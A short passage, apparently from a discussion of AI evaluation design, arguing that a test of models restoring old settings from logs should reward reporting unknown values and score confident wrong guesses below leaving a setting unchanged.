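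Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in translating parameters, following identifiers and ordering calls than the models in the published experiments, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But if an old value is in neither the log nor the account, even a better model can only guess it. The test should therefore give credit for reporting a value as unknown, and count a confident wrong guess as worse than leaving the setting alone.
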